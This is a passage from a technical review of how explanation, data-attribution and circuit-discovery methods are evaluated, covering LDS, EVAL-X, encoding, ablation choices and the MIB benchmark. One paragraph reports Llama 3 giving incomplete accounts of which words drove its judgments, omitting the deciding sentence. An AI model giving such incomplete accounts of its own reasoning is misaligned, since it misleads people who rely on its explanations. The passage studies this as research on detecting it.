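| CelebA | 8.7 | 11.02 / 15.07 | 0.942 / 0.896 |
| ArtBench-2 | 5.1 | 168.37 / 187.61 | 0.840 / 0.769 |

LDS and the removal test agree on all three datasets. Because LDS tracks the model's loss and the removal test tracks changes in the images themselves, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that D-TRAK's higher LDS reflects a real improvement. But the removal test compared D-TRAK only with TRAK and random removal, and the LDS comparisons used the final checkpoint of each trained network, which suits D-TRAK better than TRAK. On ArtBench-2, TRAK reached a comparable LDS with the best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels. Zheng and colleagues consider that too much computation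 to be realistic, but it means that part of D-TRAK's advantage is that it needs less computation.

D-TRAK also had a higher LDS than datamodels in these experiments, even though datamodels match the metric most closely. Datamodels are noisy when fitted to too few retrained models, and training enough diffusion models would take an extremely large amount of compute. As with the search methods for text, a matching objective helps only if the method can optimise it.

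In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) divided the trainable parameters of an image generator into 128 groups and computed LDS using the gradients from one group at a time. Some groups had much higher scores than others, so the researchers designed an attribution method that learns how much weight to give each group.

LDS motivated the method, but it isn't the training signal. The training loss involves no retrained models. It starts from the ranking that an existing attribution method produces, treats the top $k$ training examples as if they were correct, and adjusts the weights $w$ to minimise

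$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{\lVert\tilde\tau(w)\rVert_2}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k}\tilde\tau_i(w)$$

where $\tilde\tau(w)$ is the list of weighted scores. The method updates the top $k$ after every step. The loss is lowest when $k$ examples share all of the credit equally and the rest get none, so it encourages a clear separation between the top examples and the others, whether or not the top ones are correct.

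The main risk is therefore that the method reinforces the mistakes of the ranking it starts from. A gain in LDS after this training would be informative, because the loss doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues also created a test that needs no retraining. They trained an image generator on 600 pictures of known subjects, styles and backgrounds, generated new combinations, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training images shared the relevant feature. A shared feature doesn't prove influence, since the model could have learned to draw a beach, for example, from other pictures. However, the test doesn't use the sums over random subsets that define LDS.

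## When a trained model is part of both the explainer and the test

LIME and SHAP query a model many times, often thousands, to explain one input. Some methods do most of the computation in advance by training a selector to pick out the important features in one step. The selector can learn alongside a predictor that predicts the label from the selected features alone, as in the text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues described. An evaluation that uses this predictor, or another trained in the same way, shares a trained model with the method.

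### Training a selector and a predictor together

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which selects at most a fixed number of features. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary from one input to the next. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective of both methods in one form:

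$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)-\lambda R(s)\Big]$$

The training loss is the negative of this quantity. The selector $q_\beta$ takes the input $x$ and draws a list $s$ of ones and zeros, one per feature. The function $m$ hides every feature whose entry in $s$ is zero, and the predictor $p_\theta$ gives a probability for the label $y$ from the remaining features. In INVASE, the penalty $R(s)$ is the number of selected features. L2X has no penalty but limits the selection to $k$ features, and its labels come from the model it explains.

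*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X's objective is a lower bound on the likelihood of the selector and predictor treated as a single model. The objective therefore rewards the selector and predictor for predicting well together, regardless of how information passes from the selector to the predictor.

The predictor's accuracy on the selected features is almost the same as the training objective for these methods. Chen and colleagues did not rely on it in the L2X paper. They used synthetic data with known important features, and they measured *post-hoc accuracy*, which is how often the original model repeats its own decision when it receives only the selected features and zeros elsewhere. With ten words from a film review, the original model did so over 90 per cent of the time. L2X also replaces features with zeros during training, so the method and the test share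 a replacement value, but it matters more here that the original model never trained alongside the selector.

### A code made of two corner pixels

Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show a cat and half show a dog, and every corner pixel is the same shade of grey. The selector takes the whole photograph as input and keeps one pixel, the top-left if the animal is a cat and the bottom-right if it is a dog. Three networks then classify the animal from that pixel.

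| Network | What a visible top-left pixel meant in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained with the selector | Always a cat | 100% |
| New network trained on the selector's choices | Always a cat | 100% |
| Evaluator trained on random masks | A cat or a dog, equally often | 50% |

The predictor has not learned to recognize cats or dogs. The selector classifies the image and conveys the label through the position of the pixel it selects, which the researchers call *encoding*. As the second row shows, training a new network on the selector's choices does not prevent this, because the new network learns the same code.

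This arrangement scores higher under the objective than one that selects pixels showing the animal. Suppose another selector keeps 20 pixels around the ears, from which the predictor gives the correct animal a probability of 0.95. This selector and predictor together score $\log 0.95 - 20\lambda$, or about $-0.05 - 20\lambda$, under INVASE's penalty. The corner pixels score $0 - \lambda$, which is higher for any penalty weight.

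Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty that grows with the number of features kept will keep at most one. Codes can also represent uncertainty, because the predictor can attach a different set of probabilities to each mask. With at most two of 784 pixels visible, there are 307,721 possible masks.

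L2X was derived as a way to find the features that carry the most information about the model's output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this interpretation holds only if the predictor gives the true probability of the label given the values of the visible features. For a grey corner pixel that probability is one half, but the jointly trained predictor outputs a probability of zero or one.

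### Finding the code with EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues designed an evaluator, EVAL-X, that cannot learn the code. During training, each feature is visible with probability one half, whatever the image contains:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\Big[\log p_\eta\big(y\mid m(x,r)\big)\Big]$$

Since the random mask $r$ doesn't depend on $x$, the positions of the visible features carry no information about the label. A perfectly trained EVAL-X gives the true probability of the label given any set of visible features.

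The paper that introduced REAL-X compared each method's own predictor with EVAL-X on MNIST's handwritten digits. BASE-X uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy by its own predictor | Accuracy by EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96 per cent accuracy from a single pixel per image. On the same pixels, EVAL-X reached 11.4 per cent, about the same as always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. A person who didn't know the code could not read the digits from those pixels.

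L2X's result is an extreme case, partly because of how the researchers chose its settings. For each method, they used the smallest number of features that kept the predictor's accuracy within 5 per cent of a model with the full image. A method that encodes passes this test with one pixel, so this rule tends to select the settings in which encoding is strongest. The original L2X paper used a simpler task with only two digits and kept four of 49 patches.

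The drops were similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent and BASE-X from 74.3 to 51.7, close to chance for two classes of nearly equal size.

### REAL-X and its resemblance to the evaluator

REAL-X removes the code by training the predictor and the selector separately. The predictor trains on random masks, with the same objective as EVAL-X. The selector then learns to choose features from which this predictor gives the correct label a high probability, with a penalty for each feature chosen. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn to associate a selected position with a label.

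This is a reasonable repair, but it also makes EVAL-X a matched metric for REAL-X. The paper describes the method as "mirroring our evaluation procedure". REAL-X trains its selector to choose features from which a network trained with random masks predicts well, and EVAL-X then measures how well another network trained with the same random masks predicts from those features. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X train their selectors with a different kind of predictor.

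Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X controls for the optimiser, but not for the match between the model used to train the explainer and the model used to test it. Replacing the joint predictor with a separate one creates this match and also stops the explainer from encoding the prediction in its choice of features, so the 30-point gap between BASE-X and REAL-X on MNIST could reflect both effects.

A smaller experiment comes closer to separating them. On three synthetic datasets with 11 features each, the researchers replaced EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for each possible set of features, trained without random masks. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. REAL-X led the next-best method by 0.012, 0.021 and 0.005 under EVAL-X, and by 0.025, 0.019 and 0.006 under the separate models. If the shared masks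 had produced this lead, it should have shrunk, but it grew on two datasets and fell by only 0.002 on the other.

Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists had not been trained on randomly masked images and did not know any code a method might use to signal the label through its choice of regions, so this is good evidence that REAL-X's advantage is real, at least for this diagnosis.

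EVAL-X also helps catch ordinary overfitting. On MNIST, REAL-X's own predictor was 7 points more accurate than EVAL-X on the same selections, although the two networks have the same objective. The selector had probably found sets of pixels that suited REAL-X's predictor in particular.

### Encoding that the evaluator still rewards

Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but a selector can still hide information that it used. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both problems. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v = a$ their values, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the explanation selects exactly that set. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that it really makes,

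$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\, E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

An explanation encodes when knowing that it selected certain features gives information about the label beyond what their values give. For the top-left pixel in the earlier example, the probability of "cat" is 1 given that the explanation selected it, but 0.5 given only its value. An explanation that always selects the same features can't encode, because its selection gives no information about the input.

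A less obvious case is a hidden switch, a feature that determines which other features matter but is left out of the explanation. For example, troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. An explanation that shows only the relevant image depends on the troponin result but omits it.

Puli and colleagues analyse this case with three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label matches $a$ nine times out of ten when $c$ is 1, and matches $b$ nine times out of ten when $c$ is 0. An evaluator that sees only $a$ should assign a probability of 0.7 to the label matching $a$, because half the time the label depends on $b$ instead. The table shows the average log probability that a perfect EVAL-X would give the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

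| Selected features | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ counts | No | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of $a$ and $b$ counts | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 |

The best explanation reveals the switch, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, a property they call *weak detection*. But among explanations limited to one feature, the one that leaves out the switch scores highest. EVAL-X therefore fails *strong detection*, which requires every non-encoding explanation to outscore every encoding one.

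ROAR and FRESH test how well a retrained model predicts the label from the features an explanation leaves out. Both fail even weak detection because they give the hidden-switch explanation a perfect score. Without the coin that counts, the other two coins don't help predict the label.

The limit on features also partly undoes REAL-X's fix. On the earlier synthetic datasets, REAL-X could select several features and always included the switch, while the other methods included it between 24 and 62 per cent of the time. Puli and colleagues built images in which a colour determines which of two animal photographs sets the label, then allowed REAL-X to select only one of four patches. On every image, it selected the photograph that set the label and left out the colour.

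Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ measures how much information the choice of features carries about the label beyond their values, and it is zero only when there is no encoding. On the animal images, the hidden-switch explanation scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, and an explanation that always selected the same patch scored −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with −0.87 for the hidden-switch explanation and −0.61 for the same-patch one.

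This success follows almost directly from the formula, because the penalty measures the property in the definition. It also depends on the weight $\alpha$. The theorem behind STRIPE-X guarantees that some weight will correctly rank any given pair of an encoding and a non-encoding explanation, but not that one fixed weight works for every pair. Puli and colleagues used a weight of 20, which correctly ranked their known examples.

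Strong detection is also a demanding standard. It ranks an explanation that always shows an irrelevant patch above one that finds the relevant photograph but hides the colour, though many users would prefer the second. STRIPE-X is more useful for detecting encoding than for ranking explanations.

The alarm works without knowing how an explanation was produced. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to list all the words it had used to judge short film reviews. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap their two adjectives, one about the reviewer's day and one about the film. On more than 70 per cent of the data, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

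### Explanations that know the label

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad do not train a selector, but they can leak information through the choice of which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that if the chosen class is the true label, the explanation can make that label look more likely than the full input does. In a hypothetical example, a patient has a 55 per cent chance of readmission based on the full hospital note. If the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80 per cent.

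Methods without access to the true label provably can't, on average, beat the full input in this way. Using the model's predicted class therefore avoids leaking the true label, but it can still make the prediction look too certain for some inputs.

To compare methods, they train an evaluator on random masks, much as EVAL-X does. (They call it a surrogate, but it is a full neural network, unlike LIME's linear model.) Their score, *iAUC*, is a form of insertion. It averages the log probability that the evaluator gives the correct label when it sees the top $n$ per cent of features:

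$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\log p_{\text{eval}}\big(y \mid m(x,\text{top}_n(e))\big)\Big]$$

Without access to the true label, the ranking with the best iAUC keeps the evaluator's probabilities for all the classes as close as possible to those for the full input. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The paper's new method, SHAP-KL, computes Shapley values for

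$$v_x(s) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{eval}}(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{eval}}(y\mid m(x,s))\big)$$

FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce these values in one step. Like iAUC, both methods use the divergence and a network trained on random masks. They don't maximise iAUC itself, because Shapley values average over all sets of features, while iAUC uses only the series of sets that one ranking produces.

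The results separate the effects of the shared ingredients. SHAP-S replaces the original model in SHAP with a network trained on random masks, and SHAP-KL also replaces the class probability with the KL divergence. Scores closer to zero are better, and methods that need a class use the predicted class.

| Method | Shares with iAUC | Heart recordings | Retina images | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
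| SHAP | Neither | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | Network | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | Network and divergence | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Network and divergence | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | Network and divergence | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| LIME | Neither | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |

Sharing the network made almost no difference to SHAP. Sharing the divergence as well brought a clear gain on the heart recordings, a slight gain on the retina images and a slight loss on the hospital notes. On CIFAR-10, the gain was much larger, from −1.461 to −1.008. But LIME tied for the best score on the notes, and Grad-CAM nearly matched REAL-X on the heart recordings. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not optimise iAUC directly and that others can therefore outperform them.

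The retina scores are less trustworthy. The test images were split evenly among five grades of disease, so a network that gave each grade a 20 per cent probability would score −1.61, about the same as SHAP, SHAP-KL and LIME. In the original data, 73.5 per cent of the images were normal, and an evaluator that learned those proportions would do badly on a balanced test. Puli and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where an evaluator's errors let partial inputs score higher than the full input.

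### What random masks leave open

A separate evaluator shows whether the selected features carry information about the label, not whether the original model uses them. Suppose a classifier relies on a cat's ears, but the whiskers are equally informative. An evaluator trained on random masks learns to use either, so it can score an explanation that selects the whiskers as highly as one that selects the ears. Training the evaluator on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels doesn't solve this, because the whiskers predict those outputs too.

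The choice of training masks also matters. If each of 784 pixels is visible with probability one half, the average mask shows 392 pixels, and almost every mask shows between 320 and 460. An explanation with ten pixels is unlike any input the evaluator was trained on. A perfectly trained evaluator would still give the right probabilities, but a real network has to extrapolate.

EVAL-X's own error probably explains part of INVASE's low score on MNIST. Jethani and colleagues report that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. A selection that hardly varies can encode little about the digit, so most of the 93.1 per cent accuracy of INVASE's predictor should come from the pixels' values. Yet EVAL-X reached only 50.3 per cent on those pixels. INVASE's predictor could specialise in one set of pixels, while EVAL-X had to handle many different sets.

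Such errors would favour REAL-X. Its selector learned from a predictor trained on the same kind of masks, which would have steered it away from sets of pixels on which such networks do badly. The test with 2,048 separate models showed no sign of this advantage, but it used only 11 features, so random masks covered every possible set many times, whereas on images they cover almost none. Scoring the same selections with an evaluator trained on much sparser masks would show how much of REAL-X's lead on MNIST depends on the masks it shares with EVAL-X.

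## Circuit discovery in language models

Researchers also attribute a language model's output to parts of the model itself. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components or connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. To test a circuit, researchers keep it intact, disable the rest of the network and measure how close the output stays to the full model's. Most automatic methods for finding circuits optimise the result of this test or an estimate of it, so nearly every method in a comparison has an objective that matches the metric to some degree.

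### Disabling part of a network

The most studied behaviour is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Most of the work uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters.

Language models of this kind consist of attention heads and small feed-forward networks called MLPs. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can change what one component passes to another without changing any other connection. Each connection is called an *edge*, and GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 of them.

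*Ablation* replaces the signal on an edge, or a component's whole output, to remove the information it carries. The new value can be zero, the average over many prompts, or the same component's value on a different prompt. The last option is *activation patching*, also called resample ablation. Many papers call it counterfactual ablation when the other prompt is a close variant with a different answer, such as the same sentence with other names. Choosing a replacement value raises the same problems inside the network as it does for pixels.

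Let $p_M(\cdot \mid x)$ be the full model's probabilities for the next word after prompt $x$. Let $p_C(\cdot \mid x, \tilde x)$ be the probabilities when every edge outside circuit $C$ carries its value from the altered prompt $\tilde x$. A common test measures the average KL divergence between the two:

$$D(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid x,\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

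A lower value means a more *faithful* circuit. Other versions compare the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one before and after the ablation.

### What each method optimises

| Method | Objective | Main metrics in the original paper | Same ablation in search and test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Remove edges while $D(C)$ rises little | Overlap with circuits found by hand; $D(C)$ on held-out text | Yes, for $D(C)$ |
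| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Gradient estimate of each edge's effect | Overlap with circuits found by hand | Does not apply to overlap |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | A more accurate estimate of the same effect | Faithfulness | Yes |
| Edge Pruning | Train a mask to minimise $D(C)$ with few edges | $D(C)$ on held-out prompts | Yes |
| Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) | Train a mask to minimise the ablation loss with few edges | The same loss | Yes |

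Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, a greedy search. It starts with the whole network and works back from the output. At each component it ablates the incoming edges one at a time, and it removes an edge $e$ for good if

$$D(C \setminus e) - D(C) < \tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ controls the size of the final circuit. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On another task, continuing a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues measured $D(C)$ on held-out text, with the same kind of ablation as in the search. The text is new, but the metric is the quantity that ACDC minimises.

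Ablating edges one by one is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced it with a linear approximation that scores all the edges after two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect on a metric $m$ is

$$(\tilde y_u - y_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v}$$

where $y_u$ and $\tilde y_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and altered prompts, and $h_v$ is the input to $v$. This estimate fails where the output has levelled off, as the plain gradient does for input features. EAP-IG therefore averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts.

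Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered circuits found by hand, a metric that EAP does not compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the paper on EAP-IG, gives a reason to distrust that metric. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0 per cent. On the date task, the corresponding circuit reached 51 per cent. A circuit can apparently include nearly all the expected components and still lack connections it needs. The hand-found circuits are also an uncertain standard, since Conmy and colleagues expect them to contain extra edges and miss important ones.

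Faithfulness avoids this problem, but it is much closer to what the methods optimise. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, uses faithfulness as the primary metric for both discovery and evaluation. The procedure ranks edges with EAP-IG and adds them until faithfulness reaches 85 per cent. On the prompts used for that selection, the 85 per cent score only reflects the stopping rule, and the finding is the number of edges needed to reach it.

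Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimise the test quantity by gradient descent. Each edge gets a mask value $z$ between 0 and 1, and passes on

$$z\,y_u + (1-z)\,\tilde y_u$$

so that $z = 1$ keeps the original signal and $z = 0$ replaces it fully. The training loss is the KL divergence plus a penalty for keeping too many edges. After training, the method rounds the mask values to zero or one. Bhaskar and colleagues then report the KL divergence under the same kind of ablation.

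"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" notes that earlier work tested circuits on the examples used to find them. It uses separate splits instead, with 200 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts for training and 36,084 for testing. On these prompts, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the known circuits exactly in two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into network weights.

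*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces uniform gradient sampling, which also trains a mask but estimates each edge's gradient from randomly sampled mask values. With counterfactual ablation, the method found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges.

The shared objective doesn't give either mask method an unfair advantage over ACDC, because ACDC minimises the same divergence under the same ablation. The comparison shows that gradient descent on a mask optimises the divergence better than greedy removal does. The gradient estimates are at more of a disadvantage because they score each edge as if the rest of the network were intact.

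### An ablation chosen to minimise the loss

Li and Janson's main proposal, *optimal ablation*, fits the ablation to the metric as well. It replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M_a$ is the model with that component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the expected losses for constant replacements, so it cannot be lower than their minimum.

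Their argument for this choice is strong. An ablation can do harm by deleting information about the prompt or by giving the network false or contradictory information, which they call *spoofing*. Replacing a component's output with a constant already deletes all the information it carried about the prompt. If zeros or values from another prompt raise the loss further, the extra loss must come from spoofing.

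At 1,000 edges on IOI, circuits found and tested with optimal ablation had a loss 62 per cent lower than those with mean ablation, 88 per cent lower than those with resample ablation and 32 per cent lower than those with counterfactual ablation. The definition of optimal ablation implies a lower loss than mean or resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, because counterfactual values depend on the prompt and can reveal some of its content.

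Circuits found by hand provide a check that is independent of the optimisation. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent below the hand-found circuit's, whereas under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84 to 85 per cent below the hand-found circuit's. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since the people who found the circuit by hand had studied the mechanism closely. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the hand-found circuit being nearly right.

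Li and Janson's comparison under optimal ablation gives UGS an advantage. UGS trained its mask and the ablation constants together. ACDC and EAP cannot optimise the constants for every candidate circuit, so Li and Janson tested circuits that these two methods had found with counterfactual ablation.

### How much the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in any ablation test, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what value to insert, and whether to treat each position in the sentence separately. The seven earlier studies it reviews all used different combinations.

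The IOI circuit, found by hand, originally scored 87 per cent, meaning it kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable ways of testing it gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. Ablating edges instead of components raised the score, while ablating at every position lowered it. The version that best represents the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit's preference for the right name was stronger than the full model's.

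The result also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit does so by 2 and 4. Dividing the averages gives 100 per cent, but averaging the two percentages gives 140. The original study divided the averages, which hides large errors on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands.

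They also found higher scores when the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John") than when it comes second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for EAP. A circuit found on prompts with the repeated name second had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the repeated name first. A circuit therefore does not always score better on the kind of prompt it was found on.

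The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. One of the Tracr models computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only the position of each letter. Resample ablation, which substitutes values from other prompts, preserves this information because position is the same in every prompt, so the edge is unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but scored the results against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and no method recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues scored against the circuit needed under resample ablation and applied all the methods to edges, all three they tested recovered it perfectly.

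This matches a method to an answer key, which is legitimate if the claim specifies the ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including the components that make it output a name at all. Mean ablation keeps that context in place and tests for the components that select between names.

Later work identifies other evaluation choices that can affect results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that evaluators often keep all the outgoing connections of a selected component, which lets the circuit use edges that the search did not choose. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways because relying on a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods, but two of the six and part of a third use the same normalised faithfulness formula.

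### A common benchmark and its ranking

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fix these choices for everyone. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses set pairs of original and counterfactual prompts, and a private test set. For a circuit $C$, the full network $N$ and the fully ablated network $\varnothing$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

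where $m$ measures the preference for the right answer over the counterfactual one. Let $C_k$ be a method's circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. The benchmark's two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's behaviour, mistakes included, so zero is best. Mueller and colleagues separate these two goals because earlier studies often pursued one and reported the other. UGS was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, which they call unsurprising because UGS trains for closeness to the full model.

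They also trained a small model to solve IOI with a known circuit. For this model they report AUROC, with the circuit's edges as the positive examples.

| Method | Ablation in the search | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 on IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP | Optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
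| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS | Counterfactual | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Exact patching of each edge | Counterfactual | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Information flow routes | None | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Random | None | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

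EAP-IG on inputs has the best average on both CMD and CPR. The three EAP rows differ only in the ablation, so they are more useful for judging the effect of matching the search to the test. The benchmark tests with counterfactual ablation, and EAP with counterfactual ablation beats EAP with mean ablation in all 11 combinations of model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then resembles the test. They add that counterfactual prompts also isolate the task more precisely, which would be an advantage independent of the match.

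The order reverses on the known circuit, where the score does not involve ablation, and the counterfactual version comes last of the three. The top-ranked method, EAP-IG (inputs), ties on this circuit with information flow routes, which only compares vectors and makes no interventions. A result from one small model with one circuit cannot overturn the main ranking, but it provides no evidence that the large CMD gains from matching the ablation reflect better recovery of the mechanism.

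CMD is also insensitive to performance on small circuits. The integral weights every proportion of edges equally, so circuits with more than half of the network's edges make up half of the score. A method could have zero faithfulness up to 2 per cent of the edges, reach perfect faithfulness at 5 per cent, and still score about 0.035. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the hand-found IOI circuit, about 3 per cent of GPT-2 Small, so a method could fail at the sizes researchers want to interpret and still get a good CMD score.

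Researchers now use this benchmark to develop methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a public competition, starts from EAP-IG scores, refines them with edge pruning, and improves on EAP-IG. Since edge pruning trains directly on closeness to the full model, better optimisation should produce some gain in CMD.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether the faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They compute faithfulness from the KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measure how often each circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. Among circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-pruning method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the full model less often in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending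 on the method.

They attribute these errors to *context distortion*. Ablation changes the inputs of the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement signals. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the preference reversed in 96. Because these cases were selected, the result is evidence for the cause but doesn't estimate how common it is.

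However, Geng and colleagues also use an ablation test to decide which circuit is better. That test always uses resample ablation, while the faithfulness score uses resample, mean or zero ablation. They also compared circuits made by swapping edges or components in known ones. In all 14 tasks, the error rate for pairs of these altered circuits was lowest when the score also used resample ablation. On the date task, it was 4.4 per cent with resample ablation and 53.4 per cent with zero ablation. Context distortion would produce this pattern, but so would using the same ablation method for the score and the test.

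### Alignments trained on their own score

Some researchers want to know what a component represents as well as where the computation happens. They write down an algorithm that the model might follow and look for the algorithm's variables inside the network. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might include a variable for the carry, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47.

An *interchange intervention* takes the carry from the second sum and inserts it into the first. In the algorithm, this changes the answer from 42 to 32. In the network, researchers move the features that supposedly hold the carry from one run to the other and check whether the output also becomes 32. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of pairs on which network and algorithm agree:

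$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[H_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)\big]$$

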